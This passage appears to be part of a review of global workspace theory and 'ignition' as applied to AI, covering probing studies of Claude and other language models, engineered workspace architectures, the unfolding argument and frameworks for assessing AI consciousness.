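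Dehaene and Naccache regard the near-absence of recurrent activity in language models as a key difference from the brain. A transformer only reacts to input, so it cannot reproduce the spontaneous activity that marks a conscious brain at rest and that sleep or anaesthesia disrupts. The network in the 2005 simulation produced such activity and ignited without any stimulus. Dehaene and Naccache mention two partial substitutes for recurrence in language models. Successive layers carry out successive computations, and a model that keeps writing reads its own output at each step. Gurnee and colleagues add that the information fed back through the output must all pass through one token at a time, although attention lets the model retrieve earlier activity that a brain would have lost.

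Persistent activity is hard to test for in language models because attention can retrieve earlier words from the text. Dehaene and Naccache proposed a test based on trace conditioning, in which people learn to link two events separated by a gap of a second or two. Lindsey then suggested a version for Claude, in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, with unrelated words in between. For example, "violin" always leads to "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the prediction when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent, so the J-space seems to help bridge the gap. But Claude could also succeed by retrieving the first word, so success does not imply that any activity lasted.

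In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study consciousness and moral status in AI systems, distinguish a set of accessible representations from a unified stream, in which shared mechanisms control what enters. They find the evidence for the set strong and the evidence for the stream inconclusive. The lens can name only concepts that are single tokens, so counting its vectors may give the wrong capacity for the J-space, and nobody yet knows how information gets into that space. Until that mechanism is known, a sharp change at layer 38 could be many separate changes that occur at a similar depth.

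### The Ignition Index

*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) proposes a single number for how ignition-like a model is and compares 12 models. Nine are ordinary transformers from the GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 families, one is the looped transformer Huginn, and two are Mamba models, which are state-space models without attention.

The method has four steps:

1. Degrade the input by replacing each content word with a blank token with probability 1 − s, where the signal strength s takes six values from 0 to 1.
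2. At every layer, train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activity at the last token. Most of the seven tasks ask it to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.
3. Plot the probe's accuracy against the layer number ℓ and fit an S-curve with lower level a, upper level b, midpoint ℓ₀ and steepness β.
4. Average β over tasks and signal strengths.

The fitted curve is

accuracy = a + (b − a) / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

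The average β was 130.0 for the transformers and 68.7 for the Mamba models. Rahbar interprets the gap as support for GNW theory, because attention can send information from any token to any later one, which resembles a global broadcast.

As a control, Rahbar shuffled the task labels so that there was nothing to learn. In the 11 models for which this was finished, the average β fell from 113.1 to 11.8, so the probes respond to real information in the text. In the main analysis, 116 of the 504 fits (23 percent) reached the upper limit of 300 that Rahbar had set for β. Most of these were at low signal, where accuracy near chance produces meaningless curves. The control did not cover those conditions because it used only the full signal.

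The capped fits also raise the averages substantially. Without them, the transformers average 77.2 and the Mamba models 36.4. These figures imply that about a quarter of the transformer fits were at the cap and accounted for more than half of the transformers' average of 130. If the limit had been 600, the two averages would have been roughly 200 and 105. The ranking stays the same under such changes, as Rahbar points out, but the averages can be interpreted only relative to the chosen limit.

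Even the ranking of transformers above Mamba is based on only two Mamba models. Averaging the β values that Rahbar lists for each model gives about 149 for the transformers and 95 for Mamba, a smaller relative gap than the reported one, possibly because some fits are missing. The smaller Mamba model has 48 layers and a β of 111, against 135 for a GPT-2 model of the same depth, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The p-value for the overall gap is below 10⁻¹³, but it comes from comparing hundreds of individual fits, many of which share a model or a task.

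### Steep over what?

By the formula for β, accuracy climbs from 10 to 90 percent of its range over ln(81)/β, or about 4.39/β, units of depth. Rahbar's explanation of the formula gives this width in layers, but the plots and the comparison with brain data use normalised depth, which runs from 0 to 1 whatever the size of the model. The same β implies very different widths depending on which unit is used.

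| Model | Layers | Average β | Width in layers, if depth counts layers | Width in layers, if depth runs from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 60.5 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 104.7 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 204.0 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 135.3 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| Mamba 1.4B | 48 | 111.5 | 0.04 | 1.9 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 64 | 78.9 | 0.06 | 3.6 |

Rahbar probably normalises depth by the number of layers, because the profile of the larger Mamba model is described as nearly linear, which makes no sense for a transition that takes less than a tenth of a layer. If depth instead counted layers, widths of 0.07 and 0.02 would both mean that accuracy jumped between one layer and the next, and the differences between models would come entirely from the fitting procedure. With normalised depth, Mamba's transitions do take more layers, which supports a real difference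 between the architectures. But several of the transformers' transitions still take less than one layer, where the data cannot distinguish a β of 100 from one of 300. Normalising also raises β in deeper models, so a change that takes exactly one layer has a β of about 26 in a 6-layer model and 280 in a 64-layer one.

The fits behind these averages also vary widely. A steady rise across the whole depth would give a β of about 5.5, yet the "nearly linear" Mamba model averages 79. Most of its fits must be flat, with a minority of very steep ones raising the average.

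For Huginn, which repeats one block of layers, Rahbar reports a β of 111.0 across depth and 234.8 across iterations, and concludes that recurrence does sharpen ignition when measured along the right axis. On one task, the β across iterations was 299.9, close to the cap. With Huginn's usual 32 iterations and normalised depth, a β of 234.8 corresponds to a rise over about 0.6 of an iteration, so the probe's accuracy probably jumped from one iteration to the next. A loop that converges quickly to a single fixed point, as Huginn's mostly does, could produce the same jump without a threshold. It is also unclear how the two measurements differ, because the appendix says the depth curve for Huginn already counts each iteration as a layer.

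Rahbar stated four hypotheses in advance and reports that three were not confirmed in the predicted direction. Huginn was predicted to score highest across depth but fell below the transformer average. Within each family, β did not rise steadily with model size. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, β rose during training at step 256, well before the predicted point around step 2,000, when a known attention mechanism forms. A larger Pythia model showed no clear change point.

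Rahbar predicted that stronger signals would give steeper transitions, and of the failed predictions, this one matters most for ignition. Several models had their highest β when most or all of the content words were missing. The proposed explanation is that a weak signal either gets through in a single layer or fails, whereas a strong one can build up gradually. However, many of these high β values may come from the meaningless fits at low signal.

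A more serious problem is that β measures steepness over layers, while the brain recordings measure steepness over stimulus strength. Rahbar derives the formula for β from the one for the recordings by replacing stimulus strength with layer depth, but a model can be steep in one and not in the other. Suppose an attention head in layer 10 copies a word's grammatical number to the last token, with a strength proportional to the word's clarity. A probe at the last token would detect the number at layer 10 but not at layer 9, so β would be very large even though the response to clarity is graded. Conversely, a model could respond all-or-none to clarity while its accuracy rose slowly over 40 layers. Attention often moves information in one step, which might explain, without any ignition, why transformers score higher than Mamba. Rahbar acknowledges that the index measures a structural analogue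 of ignition, not ignition in time.

Rahbar's measurements could help answer the original question, because they include accuracy at every layer for six signal strengths. Plotting accuracy against strength at each layer would show whether the curve steepens with depth, as it did for the blended countries. But each curve would average over many sentences, and Rahbar weakened the signal by removing whole words rather than making each word fainter, so a sharp threshold for individual words could appear as a gradual curve. A better experiment would fade a single word toward a neutral input and record the probe's output for each sentence separately.

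## Deep learning systems built with a global workspace

The workspace-like representations in Claude arose without anyone designing them, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that they do not by themselves establish the recurrence that several theories of consciousness require. Engineers who build a workspace on purpose can include recurrence. Rahbar lists four architectural requirements for steep ignition: a medium that broadcasts to the whole system, inhibition between competing contents, recurrent activity that amplifies itself above a threshold, and limited capacity. Engineered workspaces usually have the broadcast and the capacity limit, but their competition tends to be a smooth weighting of contents, and few have self-amplifying activity.

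### Modules that compete for a few slots

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, started from networks made of many modules. In a transformer, each token position counts as a module. Modules normally exchange information in pairs, but Goyal and colleagues made them communicate through a shared memory, usually with four or eight slots. Each step works as follows:

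1. Each slot computes a query from its current content, and each module computes a key and a value. The better a module's key matches the query, the higher its score.
2. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The slot receives the average of the values, weighted in this way.
3. Two gates, each between 0 and 1, set how much new content the slot admits and how much old content it keeps.
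4. Every module reads from the slots by the same kind of matching and adds the result to its own state.

This competition is soft. With two modules, a score difference of 1 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993 and 0.007. In a harder version, only the k modules with the highest scores write to the workspace, and the softmax divides the weight among them. In both versions, the weights add up to 1 even if all the modules carry noise, so only the gates can keep a weak input out.

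A slot does feed back on itself, because its content shapes the next query and remains among the values that it can take in. Suppose that no module writes, the gates stay constant and the slot holds a single number m. Then m follows

m → i·tanh(vm) + f·m

where i is the gate for new content, f the gate for old content and v a learned weight. With i = f = 0.5 and v = 2, the slot has two stable states, at about 0.96 and −0.96. With v = 0.8, any content fades to zero. The design therefore allows bistable slots, but Goyal and colleagues measured accuracy and learning speed, which don't reveal whether training produced any. In a transformer, moreover, the memory passes from layer to layer, so a four-layer model updates it only four times.

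How much the workspace helped depended on the task. When a model had to locate a hidden object in a video, the soft version was right 71.3 percent of the time, the top-k version 71.1 percent and an ordinary transformer 70.8 percent. These differences were no larger than the variation between runs. The workspace helped much more in predicting the motion of bouncing balls. A score for how well the model kept the balls apart, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.28 to 0.92 with five slots, but was only 0.15 with two slots and 0.35 with ten. On questions about images, resetting the memory at every layer made learning much slower, so keeping content across layers was useful, although there was no evidence of attractors.

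### Translating between separately trained networks

VanRullen and Kanai (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, proposed connecting networks already trained on different tasks, such as recognising images or processing language. Each network represents its input as a list of numbers in its own latent space. The workspace is another latent space, and additional networks translate between it and the others. The main training signal for these translation networks is cycle-consistency, which means that translating from one latent space to another and back should return the original.

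In VanRullen and Kanai's design, keys and queries determine which module enters the workspace, but a very salient input has a "master key" that gives it access whatever the query. The workspace then translates the content into every module's format. These translations return to the workspace and may modify its content, "reverberating ad infinitum", which they suggest "might be what 'ignition' means".

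Whether such a loop would ignite depends on how one trip around it changes the content. Cycle-consistency trains the loop to return its input unchanged. If training succeeded perfectly, every content would be a fixed point at whatever strength it entered, like the points on the line attractors of networks trained to classify reviews. The content would persist after its input ended, but there would be no threshold between ignition and failure to ignite. A threshold requires a loop that weakens faint contents and strengthens stronger ones, and cycle-consistency penalises both changes.

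The systems that followed use these trips through the workspace for training, but seldom let content circulate once trained. In *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023) connected two modalities, such as images and text. Their system learned to translate between them with four to seven times fewer matched examples than a fully supervised one. Only one modality entered the workspace at a time, so Devillers and colleagues left competition between modalities to later work.

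Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen (2025), in *Multimodal Dreaming*, gave a similar workspace to an agent that had to move a shape to the centre of an image and turn it upright. The agent received the image and a list of the shape's properties, and the workspace gave each a fixed weight of one half. When the researchers supplied a mismatched image and list, the picture decoded from the workspace showed a shape of intermediate colour and size. A workspace with ignition would instead have to settle on one of the two inputs.

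The agent learned the task in about 20,000 steps, compared with 200,000 for the standard Dreamer algorithm, although its final performance was slightly lower. It kept working without one of its two inputs once the researchers set that input's weight to zero. A separate recurrent network predicts the next workspace state from the current one, which lets the agent practise on imagined sequences. After the input stops, content therefore continues as a changing forecast instead of a sustained state.

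Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, added learned selection to a global workspace. Their system first mixes all the modalities equally and computes a query from the mixture. It then compares this query with a key from each modality and applies a softmax to get the final weights. The researchers trained only this selector, which has 4,544 parameters, to ignore corrupted inputs. At most corruption levels not used in training, it outperformed two systems with over 20 times as many trained parameters. On classifying films by genre, learned selection scored 65.3 out of 100, compared with 60.4 for random weights. The inputs are static and the selection runs once, so the system cannot show whether any content would persist.

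### A workspace that passes through several steps

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, used the workspace to add numbers by counting. To add 3 to 2, an input module puts the 2 into the workspace, an increment module adds 1 to it three times, and an output module reads the 5. If the sum has two digits, the system outputs only the last digit. A small recurrent network, the router, assigns softmax weights to the three modules at each step.

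The router receives only the number to add, so it chooses modules by instruction and not by the strength of their content. The workspace has no memory of its own, so its old state survives only if the increment or output module writes it back. In the hand-built version, the gate acts both when a module reads the state and when it writes the result. A gate of 0.9 therefore leaves 81 percent of the strength after one increment and 15 percent after nine, and nothing restores the lost strength. This loop carries content through a sequence but has no stable high state.

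The hand-built version solved every addition, and a version that read handwritten digits and learned its own increment operation solved 90 percent. The hand-built workspace outperformed both an LSTM and a transformer on numbers left out of training in all but one test. In the handwritten-digit version, the router often kept incrementing after reaching the answer, filling the workspace with meaningless states that never reached the output.

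Newer designs apply the idea to language models. *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026) contrasts the passive memory that teams of language-model agents often share with a hub that broadcasts its content to all of them. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) mentions the Global Key-Value Workspace, which researchers built into pretrained language models. It also mentions Blum and Blum's Conscious Turing Machine, a formal model with explicit rules for competition, storage and broadcast. Designers can make such rules as strict as they like, but if a rule chose each winner from the current bids alone, there would be no hysteresis, because the previous winner would have no advantage.

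| System | What selects the content | Does the workspace feed back on itself? | Content after the input ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | Softmax over modules or over the top k | Yes, through gated slots | Lasts as long as the gates keep it |
| Devillers and colleagues | One modality enters at a time | Only in training | Not kept |
| Maytié and colleagues | Equal fixed weights | Through a separate recurrent network | Continues as a forecast |
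| Bertin-Johannet and colleagues | Softmax over modalities | Once, through the query | Not tested |
| Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen | Softmax weights from an instruction | Through the increment and output modules | Lasts only if a module rewrites it |

### Removing the slots of a workspace

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, looked for ignition directly by disabling parts of a workspace. The agents moved through a small grid world and had learned by imitating a program that supplied the correct actions. Each agent had a recurrent network and a workspace of four slots, each holding 16 numbers. A new item went into the first empty slot, or replaced the item in the first slot if all were full. Phua states that a workspace with this fixed rule tests capacity and broadcast, not competition for access.

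In each episode, the agent saw two brief cues, a colour and a type of object. After a delay it had to report first the colour and then the object. Phua routed the cues only through the workspace, so agents without a workspace were bound to fail. Phua trained 20 agents and then compared their performance with four, two or no active slots.

To measure broadcast, Phua computed the similarity A between every pair of slots by multiplying their contents number by number and adding up the products. Each slot i then received a score

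P = 1 − Σⱼ (Aᵢⱼ / total similarity of slot i to the other slots)²

and the broadcast index is the average of P over slots and time. Ignition sharpness is the steepest rise over time in the total size of the workspace's activity.

| Active slots | Both reports correct | Single decisions correct at report time | Broadcast index | Ignition sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.5% | 89.2% | 0.66 | 0.15 |
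| 2 | 28.1% | 19.6% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0% | 14.1% | 0 (by definition) | 0 |

The accuracy results show that the agents needed the workspace, but some of the figures are puzzling. If each report is one decision, the two reports cannot both be correct more often than a single decision is, so the two measures must count differently. Phua also gives the standardised difference between four and two slots as 9.70 in one place and 1.65 in another. The means and their spread fit 9.70.

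Two slots should be enough for two cues. The loss probably occurs because later items overwrite the cues sooner and because the network that reads the slots had learned to read four. A masking test supports the first explanation. After a cue entered, distracting items displaced it by the second item when there were two slots, but only after the fourth when there were four, which almost exactly matches the order in which the storage rule fills the slots.

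The fall in the broadcast index follows from its formula. With four equally similar slots, each divides its similarity among three others, so P = 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 0.67, the highest possible value when all similarities are positive. With two slots, each gives all its similarity to the other, so P = 1 − 1 = 0. The drop from 0.66 to 0.03 would occur in almost any network with these numbers of slots. The index also measures how alike the slots are rather than how many other systems receive their content.

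Phua also tested whether a simple classifier could identify the stimulus from the agent's internal state while reporting was blocked. The classifier was almost perfect with one, two, three or four active slots and failed with none. Phua calls this discontinuity "ignition-analogous" in a loose sense and makes no claim about a critical point. The jump follows from the agent's architecture, because one slot can hold a yes-or-no fact and the cue had no route into the agent without slots.

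Phua's ignition measure does not show any of the four marks of all-or-none behaviour. Detecting a steep average curve would require varying the strength of the cue, but the experiment varied the number of slots. The article reports average sharpness, not whether single trials form two groups, and it reports no test for hysteresis. The cue persists after its input ends, but a buffer that stores whatever arrives would also keep it without any threshold. Even a faint item written into an empty slot makes the activity rise within one step.

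When Phua injected a pulse of noise into the workspace, the activity that followed was simpler than in agents without a workspace (a complexity score of 0.33, compared with 0.78 for a recurrent agent). Phua suggests that disturbances may decay toward a few attractor-like patterns. But a buffer that repeats its content also produces a simple sequence, and another test is evidence against attractors. Noise with a standard deviation of only 4 percent of the typical activity in the slots reduced accuracy on the reports from 100 to 75 percent, and training with added noise did not help. A workspace with strong attractors should remove small disturbances between steps, although it could not remove noise that arrived just before the content was read.

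### Why engineers keep the competition smooth

Training adjusts each connection according to how a tiny change in it would affect the error. If the highest-scoring module takes the whole workspace, a tiny change in a losing module's score has no effect, so training gets no information about whether that module should have won. With a softmax, the losing modules still contribute a little. Goyal and colleagues made selection soft "to allow differentiability and thus easier learnability". One compromise is to choose the top k modules. Another is to select softly in training and make a hard choice in use, as in DynMM, one of the systems Bertin-Johannet and colleagues used for comparison.

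A hard choice still would not make a workspace bistable. For that, content already in the workspace has to raise its own score. The selector of Bertin-Johannet and colleagues could do this if it ran repeatedly and each result formed the next query. Suppose that a content with a share a of the workspace has the score βa + I, where I is support from the input and β the strength of the feedback. Suppose also that an "empty" option competes with a fixed score of 5, so that the workspace can admit nothing. The softmax then gives

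a → 1/(1 + exp(−(βa + I − 5)))

With β = 10, this has the same fixed points as the one-population network with w = 1, except that the input scale is ten times as large. The content therefore enters when I exceeds about 1.8 and leaves only when I falls below about −1.8. If β is below 4, each input has one stable state, so the competition is steep but not bistable.

The main difficulty would be training. Near either stable state, each repetition multiplies a small difference by about 0.07, leaving about two millionths of it after five repetitions. Near the threshold, each repetition multiplies the difference by up to 2.5, which compounds to nearly 100 over five repetitions. The training signal is therefore almost zero on most trials and very large on a few. Engineers could start with a small β and increase it during training, but the signal would still weaken as the two states formed.

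A bistable workspace would discard information. For example, combining a poster with a synopsis helps to classify a film, but an all-or-none competition would tend to exclude one of them. The system would also need a way to clear the workspace. Otherwise, the first content could block later content for too long, as it might in the detection model of Klatzmann and colleagues.

A workspace with bistable slots could hold content without rereading the input, reject inputs too weak to matter and prevent mixtures such as a shape of intermediate colour. It would also restore content that had faded, which the hand-built adding system cannot do. Like the recurrent networks that combined bistable and fading units, a workspace might use bistable slots for content that must last and ordinary slots for graded evidence.

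## Whether an all-or-none criterion requires an attractor

Most of the engineered workspaces broadcast their contents without igniting. Whether they still count as workspaces depends on what ignition contributes to conscious access, and people who apply GNW theory to artificial systems disagree about this.

### Reverberation, availability or degrees

In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Shamil Chandaria and colleagues describe one possible reading of GNW theory, which equates ignition with reverberation. On this reading, ignition is a physical event in which a critical mass of mutually connected neurons locks into activity that sustains itself, so a feedforward network cannot ignite, whatever its responses look like. They compare ignition to fire, since a simulation of a fire leaves out the burning. This reading leaves open whether feedback is enough or whether the network also needs a second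 stable state. The rate model of Joglekar and colleagues, for example, reverberates but has only one stable state.

Others think that global availability is what matters, and that an attractor is just the brain's way of achieving it. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, describe the crucial functions of a workspace as sensory areas creating contents and the workspace making them available to other areas. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) argues for a similar conclusion from what consciousness is useful for. It denies that coherent action or efficient information processing requires the specific nonlinear activation found in the brain, but it still treats processing within the workspace, and attention driven by both the stimulus and the system's goals, as necessary.

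Ignition may be unnecessary as a type of neural activation, but some of its effects are useful, which weakens the argument from usefulness. For example, Schöner and colleagues pointed out that hysteresis keeps a decision stable when the input is noisy. This stability seems to benefit coherent action.

A third view is that access comes in degrees, so a theory should not require a threshold. Some evidence fits this view. When Sergent and Dehaene showed people a masked word for longer and longer, visibility ratings rose smoothly. Some of the neurons that Pereira and colleagues recorded also fired more on confident detections than on unsure ones. Defenders of a threshold can reply, as Sergent and Dehaene did, that a smooth rise may hide several small jumps. To settle this, researchers would need to measure access to each feature of the word separately.

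### A steep response without feedback

To see how much all-or-none behaviour is possible without recurrence, consider one unit whose output depends only on its current input s:

output = 1/(1 + exp(−100(s − 0.5)))

This is the S-curve of the one-population equation, ten times as steep and without the loop. The output rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as s goes from 0.478 to 0.522. The last column of the table gives the share of trials with a clearly low or clearly high output when s varies randomly between trials around an average of 0.5.

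| Standard deviation of the input | Range of average input over which mean output goes from 0.1 to 0.9 | Trials with output below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 0.02 | 0.07 | 27% |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 83% |

Noise separates the trials into two groups but also makes the average curve less steep. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, the unit still shows both two groups of trials and a steep average curve. That curve is about three times as steep as the curve for the one-population network without feedback, which rises over an input range of 0.44.

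The unit would probably also pass the test that Sergent and colleagues applied to brain waves, because its output varies most at the threshold and stays near zero on most missed trials, however strong the stimulus was. Neither an accumulating total nor a proportional amplifier behaves this way.

However, the unit has no persistence, because its output drops to almost zero as soon as the input ends, and no hysteresis, because each input always gives the same output. It would therefore count as igniting under a criterion that requires only a steep response curve and a two-peaked distribution of outputs across trials, but not under one that requires persistence or hysteresis.

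A little feedback changes the result. Suppose that the unit's output r returns to its own input with strength w:

dr/dt = −r + 1/(1 + exp(−100(s + wr − 0.5)))

The S-curve has a maximum slope of 25, so two stable states become possible once w exceeds 0.04. With w = 0.1, the unit switches on at an input of 0.47 and off at 0.43. It still falls silent when the stimulus ends, because the high state survives without input only if w is above about 0.55. Whether this unit meets an attractor criterion for ignition therefore depends on whether the criterion requires two stable states under the same input or a state that outlasts the stimulus.

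### Copying a recurrent network

A feedforward network can also imitate persistence and hysteresis for a limited time. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), an article on recurrence in vision, explains how to unroll, or unfold, a recurrent network by making each time step a separate layer, so that all the connections point forward.

For example, 20 layers of one unit each can copy 20 updates of the tanh unit with w = 1.5, h → tanh(1.5h + I). Each layer receives the previous layer's output multiplied by 1.5, plus the input for its own time step. If the starting value is −0.86, a pulse of 1.30 to the first layer produces 0.86 in the last layer, while a pulse of 1.28 produces −0.86, as in the recurrent unit. The copy therefore has a threshold, and its final output depends on a pulse from 19 steps earlier. A longer copy would also show hysteresis if the input rose and fell slowly across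 its layers.

Doerig and colleagues use such copies against theories that tie consciousness to the pattern of causal connections in a system. Their main targets are integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory, which holds that seeing requires feedback to sensory areas. The argument has four premises:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that ultimately rely on people's reports.
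2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same input-output function.
3. Without looking inside, no experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function.
4. Researchers cannot assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because that is what they are trying to find out.

Doerig and colleagues conclude that the claim such theories make about recurrence is false if their proponents accept that the feedforward copy is conscious, and experimentally untestable if they deny it.

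They exempt workspace theories, which they interpret as theories about function, and sketch a feedforward workspace to show why. In the sketch, two networks process sensory information and pass it to a chain of layers, each of which copies its content to the next. Other networks can read any layer, so the content stays available as long as the chain continues. This satisfies the availability view, but the workspace has no threshold, so it would carry a faint content as faithfully as a strong one. Putting the steep unit at the entrance would add one.

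In a footnote, Doerig and colleagues add that the argument does apply to GNW theory if the theory claims that recurrence itself is essential. Equating ignition with reverberation therefore makes GNW theory subject to the dilemma.

### Replies to the argument

Integrated information theorists accept that a feedforward network can copy the behavior of a recurrent one. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, an earlier statement of the theory, described a feedforward network that matched a recurrent one over at least four time steps, for all 6,561 possible input sequences. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* repeats that such a copy would behave identically but not be conscious. The theory does not require ignition, and it allows that a system resting at a fixed point might be conscious.

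Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, respond that this separates consciousness from anything measurable. If a system's reports would be the same with or without consciousness, those reports are not evidence of consciousness. Yet integrated information theory bases its axioms on people's reports of their experience.

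Another reply is that matching outputs is not enough. Usher (2021), in *Refuting the unfolding-argument on the irrelevance of causal structure to consciousness*, starts from Blockhead, an imaginary robot that answers every question by looking it up in an enormous table. Most people would hesitate to credit it with thoughts, however sensible its answers. Blockhead is also a problem for the availability view, because a table could give the same outputs as a workspace without making any content available to several systems. Testing for availability therefore requires looking inside the system, which seems to go against the fourth premise.

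Usher also argues that the equivalence may hold only for fixed input-output functions and not for a network's behaviour over time or its response to structural changes. For example, if the recurrent tanh unit is in its high state and its feedback is reduced from 1.5 to 0.9, the high state no longer exists and activity fades toward zero. The same change to one connection in the layered copy lowers the value from 0.86 to 0.65 in one layer, but the value then recovers because the later connections are intact. To imitate the recurrent unit, every later connection would have to change as well.

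Doerig and colleagues treat direct stimulation of the brain as one more input, which a feedforward copy could be designed to handle. But designing such a copy requires knowing in advance which interventions it will face. According to *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*, the equivalence between copy and original has been shown only for systems that start from the same conditions and develop under identical circumstances. Feedforward copies tend to diverge from their originals after an intervention and cannot repair damage.

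The same article suggests that unrolling the human brain over even a few hundred milliseconds might take "supra-astronomical" resources. That estimate seems too high for a layer-by-layer copy. Unrolling 300 milliseconds in steps of 0.1 milliseconds would take 3,000 copies of the network, which is impractical but far from astronomical.

Other replies concern time. *Time consciousness* objects that the argument assumes time passes in discrete steps. In *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument*, O'Reilly-Shah, Selvitella and Schurger (who helped devise the original argument) prove that a recurrent network whose connections change rapidly through use is not equivalent to a fixed feedforward network. The equivalence fails over unlimited time because the recurrent network keeps modifying itself, as Closer to Truth's *O'Reilly-Shah's State Space Theory and Computational Dynamic Monism* explains.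 This matters less for ignition, which lasts a few hundred milliseconds, because over a fixed number of steps a feedforward copy could pass the changing connection strengths from layer to layer as additional values.

### What assessment frameworks ask for

A list of indicators that Patrick Butlin and colleagues published in 2023 is a common starting point for assessing whether AI systems might be conscious. Four of the indicators come from workspace theory:

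- specialised systems that can operate in parallel
- a workspace of limited capacity, with attention that selects what enters
- broadcast of the workspace's contents to all the specialised systems
- attention that depends on the current state of the system, so that the workspace can query one system after another during a complex task

None of the four indicators mentions a threshold or a self-sustaining state. Butlin and colleagues do describe ignition as a step function when they summarise the theory, and they remark that attention in transformers has nothing like it. Their list includes recurrence because broadcast has to reach the systems that process incoming information as well as those that produce outputs. State-dependent attention could produce hysteresis if a content already in the workspace made its own selection more likely, but the indicator does not require this. A system could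 therefore meet all four indicators and still respond in a completely graded way.

*A Case for AI Consciousness* has a looser broadcast requirement because it questions whether a useful workspace must send its contents back to every input system. The frameworks therefore differ on recurrence, but neither makes ignition a separate requirement.

Chandaria and colleagues object that Butlin and colleagues' work of 2023 and 2025 depends on computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computation is sufficient for consciousness. The framework Chandaria and colleagues propose describes a system at five levels. The computational level concerns the algorithm, and the level below it concerns the system's physical parts and how they affect one another. The other three levels, above and below these two, concern behaviour, the whole organism and the organism in its environment.

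At the computational level, the framework lists seven indicators, such as widespread feedback and competition for attention, but doesn't list ignition separately. Judged by architecture alone, current language models show "at best superficial or partial signs" of these indicators. Chandaria and colleagues qualify this judgment by citing Gurnee and colleagues' finding that Claude's middle layers commit sharply to one of two blended countries. They call its significance "narrow but real" because it shows that a feedforward design doesn't by itself exclude broadcast, competition for limited capacity, or a process across layers that resembles recurrence. They therefore treat the finding as evidence about access to information, not about experience.

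This assessment seems about right, though the evidence of broadcast supports it more than the sharp commitment does, because the steep unit shows that a very simple mechanism can commit sharply.

The finding has no effect at the physical level, where the fire comparison applies. Chandaria and colleagues point out that the transistors that compute one attention head do not continuously constrain those that compute another. A control program moves data between memory and processors in sequence. By that standard, a bistable network running on an ordinary computer also fails, as do the spiking simulations of the workspace. The standard requires physical parts that sustain one another, not just an attractor in the equations. Neuromorphic chips, which have physical counterparts of neurons, might meet it.

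Chandaria and colleagues combine the evidence with a person's confidence in each level to estimate the probability that a system is conscious. For current language models, the results range from below 0.01 to about 0.8. They stress that this range shows how much the result depends on the assumptions and is not an empirical estimate. They also score some indicators as partly present, but this is different from claiming that access comes in degrees, because a system can have half the features of a workspace and still admit a content either fully or not at all.

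### Tests that separate the cases

Four tests would distinguish a steep feedforward unit, a buffer that copies its content from layer to layer, a layered copy of a bistable network, and the bistable network itself.

| Test | Steep unit | Copying buffer | Layered copy | Bistable network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the input | Output ends at once | Content lasts until the final layer | Content lasts until the final layer | Content lasts |
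| Raise and lower the input slowly | Same path both ways | Same path both ways | Hysteresis, within the copy's length | Hysteresis |
| Disturb the high state slightly, once | No lasting effect | The error remains | Later layers correct the error | The network corrects the error |
| Weaken one connection lastingly | Threshold rises | Content arrives weaker | Later layers restore the content | The high state can disappear |

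The entries in the last column assume feedback strong enough for the high state to persist without input. They also ignore adaptation, which ends the high state in some models of ignition. If activity ended by itself, a researcher would therefore have to check whether its duration depended on the number of layers or on how long the neurons had been active.

Ignition experiments rarely disturb the high state, but doing so can help distinguish a buffer from an attractor, since the two can look identical when undisturbed. In Phua's agents, a small amount of noise in the workspace slots sharply reduced accuracy, as expected of a buffer. For brains, the closest equivalent in the simulations is in the model of Mejías and colleagues, where activity in area 9/46d returned after the area was briefly silenced.

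Researchers can run the last two tests on a forward pass in a language model by changing the activity or a connection at one layer and watching the later layers. The slow rise and fall test works only across tokens, and only if researchers delete the earlier text, as with loops through text.

Internal recordings can also distinguish the cases. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurrent network of four noisy units and a feedforward chain whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities at the moment of response. Recording only the input and that output cannot tell them apart, however many trials are run. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the correct network after about 17 trials, and recording all four gives the same odds after about four. These small numbers depend on knowing both candidate networks exactly, which nobody does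 for a brain.

Recording only part of a system can leave the question open indefinitely. When He and colleagues left some units unrecorded, very different networks produced identical data. In a network with two hidden units, they resolved the ambiguity by setting one of those units directly. They also prove that the number of trials needed to establish a claim can grow as the inverse square of the system's distance from the boundary where the claim becomes false. If the same holds for bistability, a network whose feedback strength is half as far from the value at which its second stable state disappears would need about four times as many trials.
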